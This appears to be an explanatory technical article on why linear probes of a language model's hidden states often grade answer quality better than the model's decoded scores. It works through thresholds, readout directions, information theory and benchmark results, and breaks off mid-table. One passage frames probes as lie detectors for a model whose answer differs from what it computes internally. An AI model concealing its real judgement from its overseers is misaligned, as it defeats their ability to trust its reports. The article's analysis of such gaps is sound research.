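# Linear probes versus decoded scores: when a language model's hidden states hold more about quality than its answer reports

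## How a language model reports a quality score, and how a probe reads one

Developers increasingly use large language models to grade text. They give the model, called a judge, a question, an answer and an instruction such as "rate this answer from 1 to 5", and treat the number it returns as a measure of quality. These scores often agree poorly with those of human raters. Researchers can also get a judgement from the same model, without changing it, by recording the vectors it computes while it processes the prompt and training a small linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict quality from those vectors. In many experiments the probe agrees better with human labels, or with known truth, than the reported score does.

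When a judge gives a wrong or coarse score, the better judgement may be missing from the model or only from its answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, investigate which is the case in 64 open-weight models. If the judgement is missing from the model, only a better model or more training will help. If it is missing only from the answer, reading the same model differently can help. Bad scores do damage because developers use judges to rank systems and to label the preference data on which they train new ones. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, also list choosing the best of several candidate answers and routing queries to the most suitable model among the uses of judges.

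The question also bears on honesty. Preference training rewards answers that people like, and Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that nothing in that training directly supervises the model's internal states. A model's answer could therefore differ from what the model computes, and a probe would then work as a kind of lie detector. But if the better judgement is present in the model's output probabilities and was lost only when a crude rule turned them into a rating, the model concealed nothing. Telling these cases apart requires some detail about where a score comes from.

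### From the prompt to a rating

A prompt might contain a question, an answer, and an instruction to reply with a single digit from 1 to 5. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, using information from that position and the ones before it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

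For the rating, the position that counts is the last one, because the model predicts the next token from there. After the final layer the model rescales the vector (the "final normalisation") and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each product is a logit:

z(t) = u(t) · h

Here h is the rescaled final hidden state and u(t) is the row for token t. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

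p(t) = exp z(t) / Σ exp z(s), summed over all tokens s

Finally a decoding rule picks one token, say "4", and the user sees that.

A language model's answer can hold far less information than the hidden states it is computed from. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied this loss of information in models that take images. They asked the models whether a given object was in a picture, required a one-word reply, and compared what linear probes could recover from the hidden states, from the highest logits, and from intermediate projections between the two. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, and a rating from 1 to 5 carries at most about 2.3 bits. Because the model computes the rating from its hidden states, the rating can never contain more about quality than they do.

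Researchers can also apply the last two operations, normalisation and unembedding, to the hidden state of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This technique, called the logit lens, gives provisional logits for each layer and needs no training.

The way software indexes hidden states complicates comparisons between layers. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) follows the indexing of a common software library, in which entry 0 is the embedding and, in the version used there, the last entry comes after the final normalisation. In that experiment, the average vector length fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, so the last "layer" was on a different scale from the rest.

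### Ways of decoding a score

The simplest rule draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which gives a sampled score that changes from run to run. Girrbach and colleagues drew ten ratings per response from each of 12 judges at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that shifts some probability toward the likelier tokens before the draw. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent gave theirs 40 to 50% of the time.

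A greedy score removes the randomness by always taking the most probable rating. It also discards everything else in the distribution. The expected score keeps it, by averaging the possible ratings with their probabilities as weights:

expected score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

Suppose a judge rates two answers separately and produces these (invented) probabilities, with nothing on ratings 1 and 2:

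| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Greedy score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.75 |

The answers tie on the greedy score, but A's expected score is half a point higher. Calculating the expected score doesn't require looking inside the model. Sampling one rating for each answer would put A ahead about 51% of the time, produce a tie 37% of the time, and put B ahead 12% of the time.

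Such ties are common. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score answers one at a time on a nine-point scale. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known preferred answer, greedy scores tied on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and on 35% with Llama 3.1 8B. The expected score picked the preferred answer in 72% and 69% of those tied pairs, respectively, compared with 50% by chance. A probe that beats a greedy score may therefore recover no more than an average over the scale's five or nine numbers would.

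The formula leaves open how to treat the probability that a model usually gives to tokens that are not ratings. Wang and colleagues apply the softmax to the rating tokens alone, so that the ratings' probabilities add up to one. Girrbach and colleagues use the raw probabilities in the sum, which lowers the score whenever the model favours some other token. Their approach also fails completely when a judge ignores the requested format, as happened with Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for evaluation.

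Instead of asking for a number, a developer can ask whether the answer is good and take the probability of "yes" as the score. The margin carries nearly the same information. It is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO:

m = z(YES) − z(NO) = (u(YES) − u(NO)) · h

The margin m is therefore a linear reading of the final hidden state, along a direction that the unembedding fixes in advance. If only the two answer tokens are allowed, the probability of "yes" equals 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the judge answers YES exactly when m is above zero. The margin and the probability then rank answers identically, but on very different scales. A margin of 5 becomes a probability of 0.993 and a margin of 8 becomes 0.9997, which is why Girrbach and colleagues saw "yes" probabilities pile up near 0 and 1.

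Forced choice restricts the model's output to two tokens, so a score can be computed from the margin between them even when the model's free reply contains neither. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for one word, YES or NO, and 113 of its 1,200 free replies included neither word.

Judges that compare two answers in one prompt also tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run the prompt once in each order and average the results, which gives the order-averaged verdict but doubles the number of runs. Averaging probabilities can give a different result from averaging verdicts. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. The average is 0.625, so A wins. If the developer had kept only the emitted verdicts, each answer would have won once and the result would be a tie. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025),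 in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, average the probabilities and note that the correction assumes a consistent bias towards one position.

Many judging prompts ask for an explanation before the score. This sometimes helps, but it changes the distribution from which the expected score is calculated. By the time the model reaches the rating, it has already written one particular explanation, and the probabilities cluster around the rating which that explanation supports. The expected score then adds little to the greedy one. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, Wang and colleagues measured an average standard deviation of 0.82 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.31 with one (converted from their 0-to-1 units).

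In Girrbach and colleagues' experiments, the model writes a paragraph of feedback before giving its ordinary rating, while the expected scores come from a different prompt that asks only for the rating. Any difference between the two therefore combines the effects of the decoding rule and of writing the feedback.

### Fitting a probe

A probe uses the same run of the model, but the experimenter must first choose a token position and a layer to read. The last position of the prompt is the natural choice because the model computes the rating's logits there. Girrbach and colleagues use that position, while Villuri and colleagues try both it and the answer token. Maiya and colleagues append a candidate verdict to the prompt and take the hidden state at that final token, after the last layer and before the final normalisation. They can then subtract the vectors for two opposite verdicts (a "contrast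 pair"). No rule for choosing the layer works everywhere, so most experimenters try several.

Next they run the judge once over every item and store one vector for each. Standardising each coordinate to mean zero and unit variance is good practice, because a penalty on the size of the weights would otherwise treat coordinates unequally.

The probe is then trained on labels, which the judge's own score never had. These may be human preferences or ratings from a stronger model. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, the labels are exact by construction. Girrbach and colleagues also try labeling answers from strong models as good and answers from weak models as bad, without anyone reading them. They found human votes from the LMArena website too weak a signal to be useful for training.

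With labels y equal to 1 for good and 0 for bad, the standard probe is a logistic regression:

ŷ = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The fit chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

−Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part penalises confident mistakes and the second penalises large weights. For numerical labels, such as average ratings from 1 to 5, ridge regression predicts ŷ = w · h + b and replaces the logarithms with squared error. Either way, the output before any squashing is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. The margin is also a weighted sum of these coordinates, but its weights come from the model's own output matrix instead of being fitted to labels.

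A probe on one hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights and one constant, for a total of 4,097 parameters. That is far fewer than the model has, but without the penalty, the probe could usually fit a few hundred training labels perfectly, including their noise. Mukherjee and Sitaram fit one of their probes to logit-lens outputs instead of the raw vector, so it has only 41 parameters, whereas full fine-tuning of the same judge would adjust 23.6 billion.

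The last step is to test the probe on held-out data, and how the data is split matters. Maiya and colleagues split it into random halves, the simplest method. If several items share a source, a random split can put near-copies of the test items in the training set. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore keep all questions about one image on the same side of the split. Villuri and colleagues hold out whole logical structures, training on 29 and testing on the thirtieth, and repeat until each structure has been tested.

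The experimenter must also choose the layer and the penalty λ without using the test items, or the reported result will be the luckiest of many attempts. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* chooses the layer inside each training set. For the smallest model, layer 18 was selected in all 30 rounds, and the precaution changed the result by no more than 0.001. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses nested cross-validation to choose the penalty from eight values ranging from 0.0001 to 1,000.

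A probe that passes such a test shows that the label can be predicted from the hidden state, a property called decodability. Whether the model uses that information when it produces its score is a separate question, and only experiments that alter the hidden states can address it. Fedzechkina and colleagues, like Mukherjee and Sitaram, make this distinction.

### Measuring the difference

Accuracy, one of four measures that recur in this literature, is the share of correct decisions. For pairs of answers, it is the share in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with a convention for ties. Wang and colleagues award half a point for a tie, while Girrbach and colleagues break ties at random, which gives the same result on average. Either convention can make a coarse judge look better than it is. For example, a judge that gets 40% of pairs right, 10% wrong and ties on the other half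 ends up with 65% accuracy.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how many of the items above a given threshold are good. In *VERS* (2026), a probe predicts where in a model's reasoning a productive moment of doubt will begin, with an AUC of 0.84. But only 769 of the 150,501 candidate places are positive, so if one intervened at the top-scoring 10%, about 95% of the interventions would be in the wrong place even if that 10% included every positive.

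Pearson correlation measures how closely scores and reference ratings follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the values matters. With Phi-4 as the judge, the probe that Girrbach and colleagues trained on preference data had higher pairwise accuracy than the ten-point written rating (0.80 against 0.74 on average), but lower Pearson correlation with single ratings (0.46 against 0.59). They suspect that the logistic training objective pushed the probe's outputs towards the extremes. The datasets also differ, which could help explain the reversal. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the written rating's correlation would not show which method is better.

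Comparing the model's reported score with the probe's reading requires the same measure on the same items and, if the measure is accuracy, the same rule for setting the threshold. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) fixes the probes' threshold at 0.5 but uses the best available threshold for the competing methods, which puts the probes at a disadvantage. Tuning the threshold for the probe but not for the reported score is more worrying, because a misplaced threshold alone can then produce a large gap.

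In the logic task, Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 candidate conclusions, half of them valid. The model answered YES to all of them, so its accuracy was 50.0%. The probe's accuracy on the same trials was 89.8%, a probe-output gap of almost 40 points. The model's margins were all above zero, but they tended to be larger for valid conclusions and separated valid from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. The probe's AUC was 0.964, so the gap is about 0.08 when the probe is compared with the margin.

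## Why a hidden state can hold more than the score

Most of Qwen3-0.6B's 40-point gap arose in the last step of the calculation, where the margin becomes an answer. That step and the one before it can only discard information, which is why probes so often beat decoded scores. For the same reason, a gap alone is weak evidence that a model has knowledge missing from its answers.

### From the final state to the answer

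In a forced choice between YES and NO, the model turns the final hidden state h into the margin m, then turns the margin into an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first step reduces 4,096 numbers to one. Two hidden states that differ only in directions perpendicular to u(YES) − u(NO) have the same margin, however far apart they are. The second step keeps only the margin's sign, so margins of 0.1 and 9 both produce YES.

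Neither operation can add information about quality. Anyone who has h can calculate m, and anyone who has m can calculate the answer, so h allows predictions of quality at least as good as those from the answer alone. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Villuri and colleagues rely on a version that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. It compares a signal with a "garbling" of it, which is any signal produced from the original by a fixed, possibly random procedure. The margin m is a garbling of h, and the answer is a garbling of m. Blackwell's result is that, for any decision, the original signal allows an expected payoff at least as high as the garbling does.

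A greedy rating on a ten-point scale carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and only if the judge uses all ten ratings equally often. A judge that gives an 8 to 70% of answers, a 7 to 20% and a 9 to 10% conveys at most about 1.2 bits per answer. The expected score is not subject to this limit because it varies continuously, but it still compresses nine independent probabilities into one number.

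### Limits of the inequality

Some gap is therefore almost inevitable, so finding one is of little interest by itself. The inequality doesn't determine how much is lost, which may be anything from nothing to the whole judgement.

A fitted probe may still not beat the margin, because it must estimate thousands of weights from limited labels and so can fall short of the best possible prediction. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) compared vectors from BERT, an early language model, with fastText vectors. BERT's vectors depend on the whole sentence, while fastText's are the same wherever a word occurs. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech, but their estimated advantage was negative in six of eleven languages, reaching −0.13 bits in Turkish. The researchers attribute this to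 the difficulty of fitting good probes on finite data.

The inequality also covers only the final-layer state at the position where the model produces its answer, but many probes read a middle layer. Later layers bring in more information from earlier positions, so the middle-layer vector at the same position does not determine the final state and can hold less information. If a probe on that vector still beats the margin, the inequality does not explain why. This applies to the Qwen3-0.6B probe, which reads layer 18. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that their probes consistently worked best on an intermediate layer, though the last layer was typically almost as good.

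The argument also fails when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers, so the model may work out something that no linear probe could have read at the end of the prompt. The inequality still holds for the state just before the final answer, but a probe on the original prompt can be less accurate than that answer. In the logic task, written reasoning improved Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy more than correcting the threshold did.

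### Information that a limited reader can use

A more basic difficulty is that the model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so by the same inequality the prompt holds at least as much about quality as they do. Pimentel and colleagues prove that the prompt and the hidden states hold the same amount if no two sentences produce the same vectors, because one could then recover the sentence from its vectors.

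*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that the kind of model developers use as judges almost always gives different prompts different final states at the last position. The difference between two prompts' states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. For any two different prompts, some choice of weights gives different states, so the difference isn't zero everywhere. The weights that make the states identical therefore have zero volume, and random initialisation avoids them with probability one. Gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that set either. In a test on 100,000 prompts, about five billion comparisons found no identical states.

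The last hidden state therefore identifies the whole prompt, even in a model that judges quality very badly or an untrained network with random weights. It thus contains everything about quality that anyone could infer from the text. By a similar argument, a margin recorded to unlimited precision would usually identify the prompt too, so the hidden state may contain no more information than the margin in the classical sense.

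The difference is how hard the information is to extract. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the difficulty is computing the input efficiently, since only one input fits. Given one layer's states at every position, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the small model GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. They have no efficient method for recovering a prompt from the last state alone.

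"Holds more" must therefore mean that a reader with limited abilities can use more. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains the enemy's plans in the classical sense but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. They fix a set V of prediction rules that the reader may use, for instance all logistic regressions. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given an input X, is the smallest average log loss that any rule in V can achieve:

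H_V(Y | X) = smallest average of −log f[X](Y), over all rules f in V

V-information is the reduction in this loss that comes from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

V must also allow the reader to ignore the input, which ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals classical mutual information. Suppose half of the answers are good, so the loss without any input is 1 bit. If the best linear probe on the hidden state has an average loss of 0.4 bits, the hidden state holds 0.6 bits of linearly usable information. Logistic regression fits a probe by minimising this loss plus a penalty on large weights.

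Unlike classical information, V-information can increase through computation. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an answer is good exactly when they match. A linear probe extracts no information about quality from them. If the next layer stores their product, a linear probe can predict quality perfectly, so the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such a transformation as making existing information more usable without creating any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to what a computationally limited observer can learn from data, where the amount of information also depends on the observer.

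A linear reader still can't gain from the step from h to m, because every linear rule applied to m is also a linear rule applied to h. The step from m to the answer usually loses information too, but it can occasionally help a linear reader because cutting the margin at zero is nonlinear. For example, the cut can remove the influence of a few extreme margins.

A linear probe suits a judge model because the model's own output layer is linear. Applied to the final state, the probe shows what that layer could have reported with a different answer direction, while a large neural network trained on the same vectors might do much of the judging itself. It is also easier to estimate how much information simple rules can extract. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear rules with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of labelled examples. Pimentel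 and colleagues argue against preferring simple probes if the aim is to estimate how much information a vector contains, because the most accurate probe gives the tightest estimate, however complex it is.

### Three places to lose a judgement

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for a model whose answers carry no information about the truth, for instance because it always answers YES. The first is a miscalibrated threshold, where the margins rank the items well but nearly all lie on the same side of zero. The second is a misaligned readout direction, where the hidden states separate good items from bad ones but u(YES) − u(NO) points in a different direction. The third is absence, where no linear reader can recover the judgement at any layer.

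| | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Effect of adding one number to every margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated threshold | High | High | Repairs most wrong answers |
| Misaligned readout direction | About 0.5 | High | None |
| Absence | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | None |

Adding a number to every margin changes which items fall above zero but not their order, so it can help only if the order is already good. Fixing a misaligned direction requires access to the hidden states or training. If the judgement is absent, the developer needs a different computation, such as a better model or written reasoning.

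A real model can have these faults at once. The difference in AUC between the probe and the margin measures the misalignment, and the accuracy gained by moving the threshold measures the threshold error. A margin can also rank items backwards, with an AUC far below 0.5, as happened in some of Villuri and colleagues' tests with arbitrary letters as answers. Reversing the margin's sign can correct the ranking, which moving the threshold leaves unchanged.

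#### A miscalibrated threshold in numbers

Suppose that margins follow a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1 for good items, and with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 for bad ones. These numbers are invented. The difference between a random good margin and a random bad one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is the same wherever the switch is, but the accuracy is not:

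| Switch at | Good items answered YES | Bad items answered NO | Accuracy, half the items good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 6 | 50% | 98% | 74% |

With the threshold at 0, the model answers YES to almost every item. Its probabilities look equally uninformative, at 0.982 for a typical bad item and 0.998 for a typical good one. The margins are centred on 5, so the threshold offset is about 3.5 standard deviations. Subtracting 5 from every margin raises accuracy from 50% to 84% without changing the model.

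Suppose that a probe on the same model's hidden states also has an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 84%. The probe-output gap is 34 points in accuracy against the forced answer but zero in AUC against the margin, because the probe's only advantage is a constant b fitted to the labels.

A developer could estimate the correction here without labels by subtracting the median margin, because half of the items are good. If only 20% were good, the median margin would be about 4.3, and subtracting it would give 68% accuracy, compared with 80% for always answering NO. Setting the threshold so that 20% of items get a YES would give about 88%, but the developer would need to know the share of good items.

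#### A misaligned direction in two dimensions

For example, a hidden state might have two coordinates, x and y. Good items are centred on y = 1 and bad items on y = −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The x coordinate is noise with the same standard deviation, unrelated to quality. A probe that reads y has an AUC of 0.92. If the model's answer direction points along x, the model's answer margin has an AUC of 0.5, and shifting the margin doesn't help because good and bad items have the same distribution of margins.

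Partial misalignment lowers the AUC less than one might expect. If the answer direction is at an angle θ to the y-axis, the AUC is Φ(√2 · cos θ). This is still 0.89 at 30 degrees and 0.76 at 60 degrees, and it approaches 0.5 only near a right angle.

A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64 in size. An answer direction is therefore unlikely to track quality well by chance. For the answer to reflect quality, the threshold at which it switches must also fall within the range of the margins. Villuri and colleagues conclude that "concealment is generic". However, training pushes the answer direction towards whatever predicts the right token, so the geometry is weak evidence of how often the answer and quality directions are misaligned in practice.

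If some coordinates are much noisier than others, the best direction for separating good states from bad ones avoids them and may point well away from the line between the average good state and the average bad one. A large angle between the score's direction and that line therefore doesn't show that the score misses information. In one of Villuri and colleagues' larger models, the cosine between the margin's direction and that line was only 0.26, yet the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions as well as the probe's direction did.

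### How much survives into the logits

The yes-or-no experiment on pictures by Fedzechkina and colleagues measures the loss directly. One set of pictures showed computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, some of them degraded with noise or blur. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the linear probes gave these results:

| Read from | Type of noise (accuracy) | Colour of the object (accuracy) | Size of the object (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
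|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Top two logits (yes and no) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| All variants of yes and no | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| As many logits as layers | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The two answer logits lose almost all the information about the scene. That isn't a flaw when the question doesn't depend on the missing fact, such as the number of other objects. But noise does change the models' answers, and the logits carry little information about it either. The paper describes noise as predictable with high accuracy from the two logits, yet on these scenes they reduce the squared error for the amount of noise only from 1.00 to 0.78, while the hidden state reduces it to 0.01.

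A probe can recover much of the information if it reads more logits. In the three models, which have between 33 and 41 layers, a few dozen logits are enough to recover the object's colour about as well as the best hidden state does. Much of what a probe finds beyond the margin could therefore be available without access to hidden states, but only to someone who trains a second probe on the logits of tokens that were never candidate answers. These results are about pictures, and a judgement of quality might be easier or harder to recover from the logits.

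Commercial services often return only the 20 highest logits for each query. When Fedzechkina and colleagues applied the same limit, the best accuracy for colour fell to 0.48, which was still about four times the baseline.

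## Benchmark comparisons when one answer is scored at a time

A judge that rates one answer at a time, without a second answer or reference solution for comparison, tends to give high scores. Girrbach and colleagues measured this on 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a public training set that pairs an answer GPT-4 preferred with one it rejected. On a ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 72B and Selene-1 70B, a model fine-tuned for judging, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8, and the preferred answers scored only slightly higher. When nearly all ratings fall on two or three values, many pairs tie, and a one-point change between repeated samples can reverse a ranking.

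### What ties hide

Each judge in this test has two agreement rates. Strict agreement counts a pair as correct only if the preferred answer gets the higher rating. Lenient agreement counts ties as correct too, so the difference between the rates is the share of ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 3 70B has a strict rate of 50.1% and a lenient rate of 92.6%. It therefore tied on 42.5% of pairs and got 7.4% wrong. Breaking the ties at random would win half of them:

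50.1% + 42.5% / 2 ≈ 71%

The result is always the midpoint of the two published rates, which makes it easy to calculate for other judges:

| Judge | Scale | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy with random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 61.6% |
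| Qwen2.5 72B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% | 61.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

When Llama gives two answers different ratings on the five-point scale, it rates the better one higher 87% of the time, compared with only 55% for InternLM. Moving to a ten-point scale halves InternLM's ties but leaves its accuracy at about 51%, while Llama's accuracy rises by about three percentage points.

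### Four scores from the same judge

Girrbach and colleagues then compared written ratings with expected scores, the probability of "yes" and probes on ten collections of answer pairs. The judge scores the two answers separately. These are the average accuracies:

| Judge | Written, 1–5 | Written, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
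| Qwen3 14B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |

The probes in this table were trained on the Tülu preference pairs. Probes trained only to distinguish strong models' answers from weak models' answers scored within 0.01 of these probes.

Phi-4's probe beats the model's written rating on a ten-point scale by six points, but so does the model's expected score, which needs no labels. For Qwen3 14B, the expected score does badly and the probe beats it by 14 points. The researchers conclude that probes extract information about quality that the output probabilities alone do not give. But the probability of "yes" from the same model is as accurate as the probe, so Qwen3's output does contain the judgement if the prompt asks a different question.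 The probe beats every score taken from the output only for Prometheus, which does not follow the format that the two probability methods require.

That comparison is a little unfair to the probes because it picks the best output score after seeing the results. A developer without labels would not know that the yes-or-no question works better for Qwen3 14B and the expected score works better for Selene. The probes did about equally well on Phi-4 and Qwen3, so their advantage may be more reliability than extra knowledge. The prompts also differ, since the probes read hidden states from a prompt that asks for separate ratings on four criteria, while the other methods ask for one overall judgement.

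The expected score does even worse on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, where its average accuracy is 0.57 and falls below 0.5 on five of the ten collections. On those five it orders pairs worse than chance, so something other than quality must be affecting it. One possible cause is that the researchers used raw probabilities, which lets tokens that are not ratings affect the score. The published tables don't include a rescaled version, so it is unclear how much of Qwen3's apparent miscalibration comes from the formula.

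### A conflict over JudgeBench

Some of the results for individual benchmarks are hard to believe. On JudgeBench, where answer length barely indicates which answer is better, the probes on Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B have accuracies of 0.88 to 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram found an average probe accuracy of 0.54 on the same benchmark, using 50 judges that saw both answers in one prompt. The models, prompts and training labels differ, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

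The written ratings that Girrbach and colleagues report have a similar oddity. For the six judges other than Prometheus, five-point ratings are right on 80 to 83% of JudgeBench pairs and 60 to 63% of pairs from UltraFeedback, another preference collection. Ten-point ratings from the same judges nearly reverse this, at 59 to 63% on JudgeBench and 76 to 82% on UltraFeedback. Adding five points to the scale is unlikely to cause such a reversal. The probes follow the pattern of the five-point ratings, with higher accuracy on JudgeBench.

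The results would look like this if some rows of the table listed the collections in a different order from others, but nothing in the paper confirms such a mistake. The mistake would not change the averages above, because an average over all ten collections doesn't depend on their order. The JudgeBench figure of 0.9 shouldn't count as evidence until someone reproduces it.

### Graded ratings

Probes do less well when measured by agreement with graded scores. Girrbach and colleagues correlated each method's scores with ratings from humans or GPT-4 on seven sets of single answers. For Phi-4, the average correlation is 0.59 for both the expected score and the written ten-point rating, compared with 0.46 for the probe. For Qwen3 14B, it is 0.48 for the probe and 0.53 for the written rating. Prometheus is again the exception, as its probes average 0.39 to 0.40 and its written rating averages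 0.36.

The researchers' suggestion that logistic training pushes the probe's outputs towards the extremes would lower Pearson correlations without changing the order of the answers. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the loss is very uneven. These are Phi-4's correlations on five of the seven sets, with the probe trained on Tülu pairs:

| Set of ratings | Answers | Written, 1–10 | Expected score | Probe |
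|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen Bench (human ratings) | 2,780 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,917 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| FLASK (human ratings) | 2,001 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| MT-Bench | 320 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Vicuna-Eval | 320 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

On the first two sets, the probe does as well as the output. Its low average comes from the other sets, two of which have only 320 answers each but count as much in the average as UltraFeedback. A probe trained to separate good answers from bad ones may also have learned a distinction that matters less on FLASK and MT-Bench. Rank correlations on the same answers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

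The paper does use rank correlation for a related task, ordering the answers of 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, with GPT-5 Mini's order as the reference. Phi-4's probe reached 0.43, against 0.42 for its expected score and 0.38 for its ten-point rating. Qwen3 14B's probe reached 0.46, against 0.41 for the probability of "yes" and 0.40 for the ten-point rating. These probes were trained on other prompts from the same Tülu collection. Probes trained on strong and weak models' answers reached only 0.33 and 0.37, below the written ratings. Matching the training data to the test therefore made a bigger difference than choosing between a probe and an output score.

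### Small models that grade through their hidden states

Prometheus suggests that a model can be poor at expressing a judgement in the required form and still supply useful hidden states. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, test this idea on models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. Their system, INSPECTOR, works in five steps:

1. Llama 3 8B writes solutions to problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). A mid-sized model is useful here because it produces both good and bad solutions.
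2. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, rates each solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects: consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. These ratings serve as the labels.
3. For each aspect, the researchers discard solutions at random until all five ratings are equally common.
4. A small model reads the same rating prompt. At each layer the researchers take the last hidden state, or the average, minimum or maximum over all positions. They compress the result to 50 numbers and add a few statistics, such as the length of the vector and how widely the model's attention spreads over the prompt.
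5. They train classifiers to predict DeepSeek's exact rating, or only whether it is at least 4. The classifiers include logistic regression, linear support vector machines, random forests and small neural networks, and they may use one layer or several.

All 30 of the best configurations that Li and colleagues list use one of the two linear methods rather than the nonlinear ones, random forests and neural networks. However, 17 of the 30 average the hidden states over the whole prompt, so they use more than the single state from which the model would produce its rating.

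The results are F1 scores. For one label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items given the label that deserve it) and recall (the share of items deserving the label that get it). The scores for the different labels are then averaged, weighted by how common each label is. Averaging the published figures over the five aspects and three datasets gives:

| Method | Exact rating | High or low |
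|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small text encoder trained on the same labels | 12% | 45% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | 18% | 52% |
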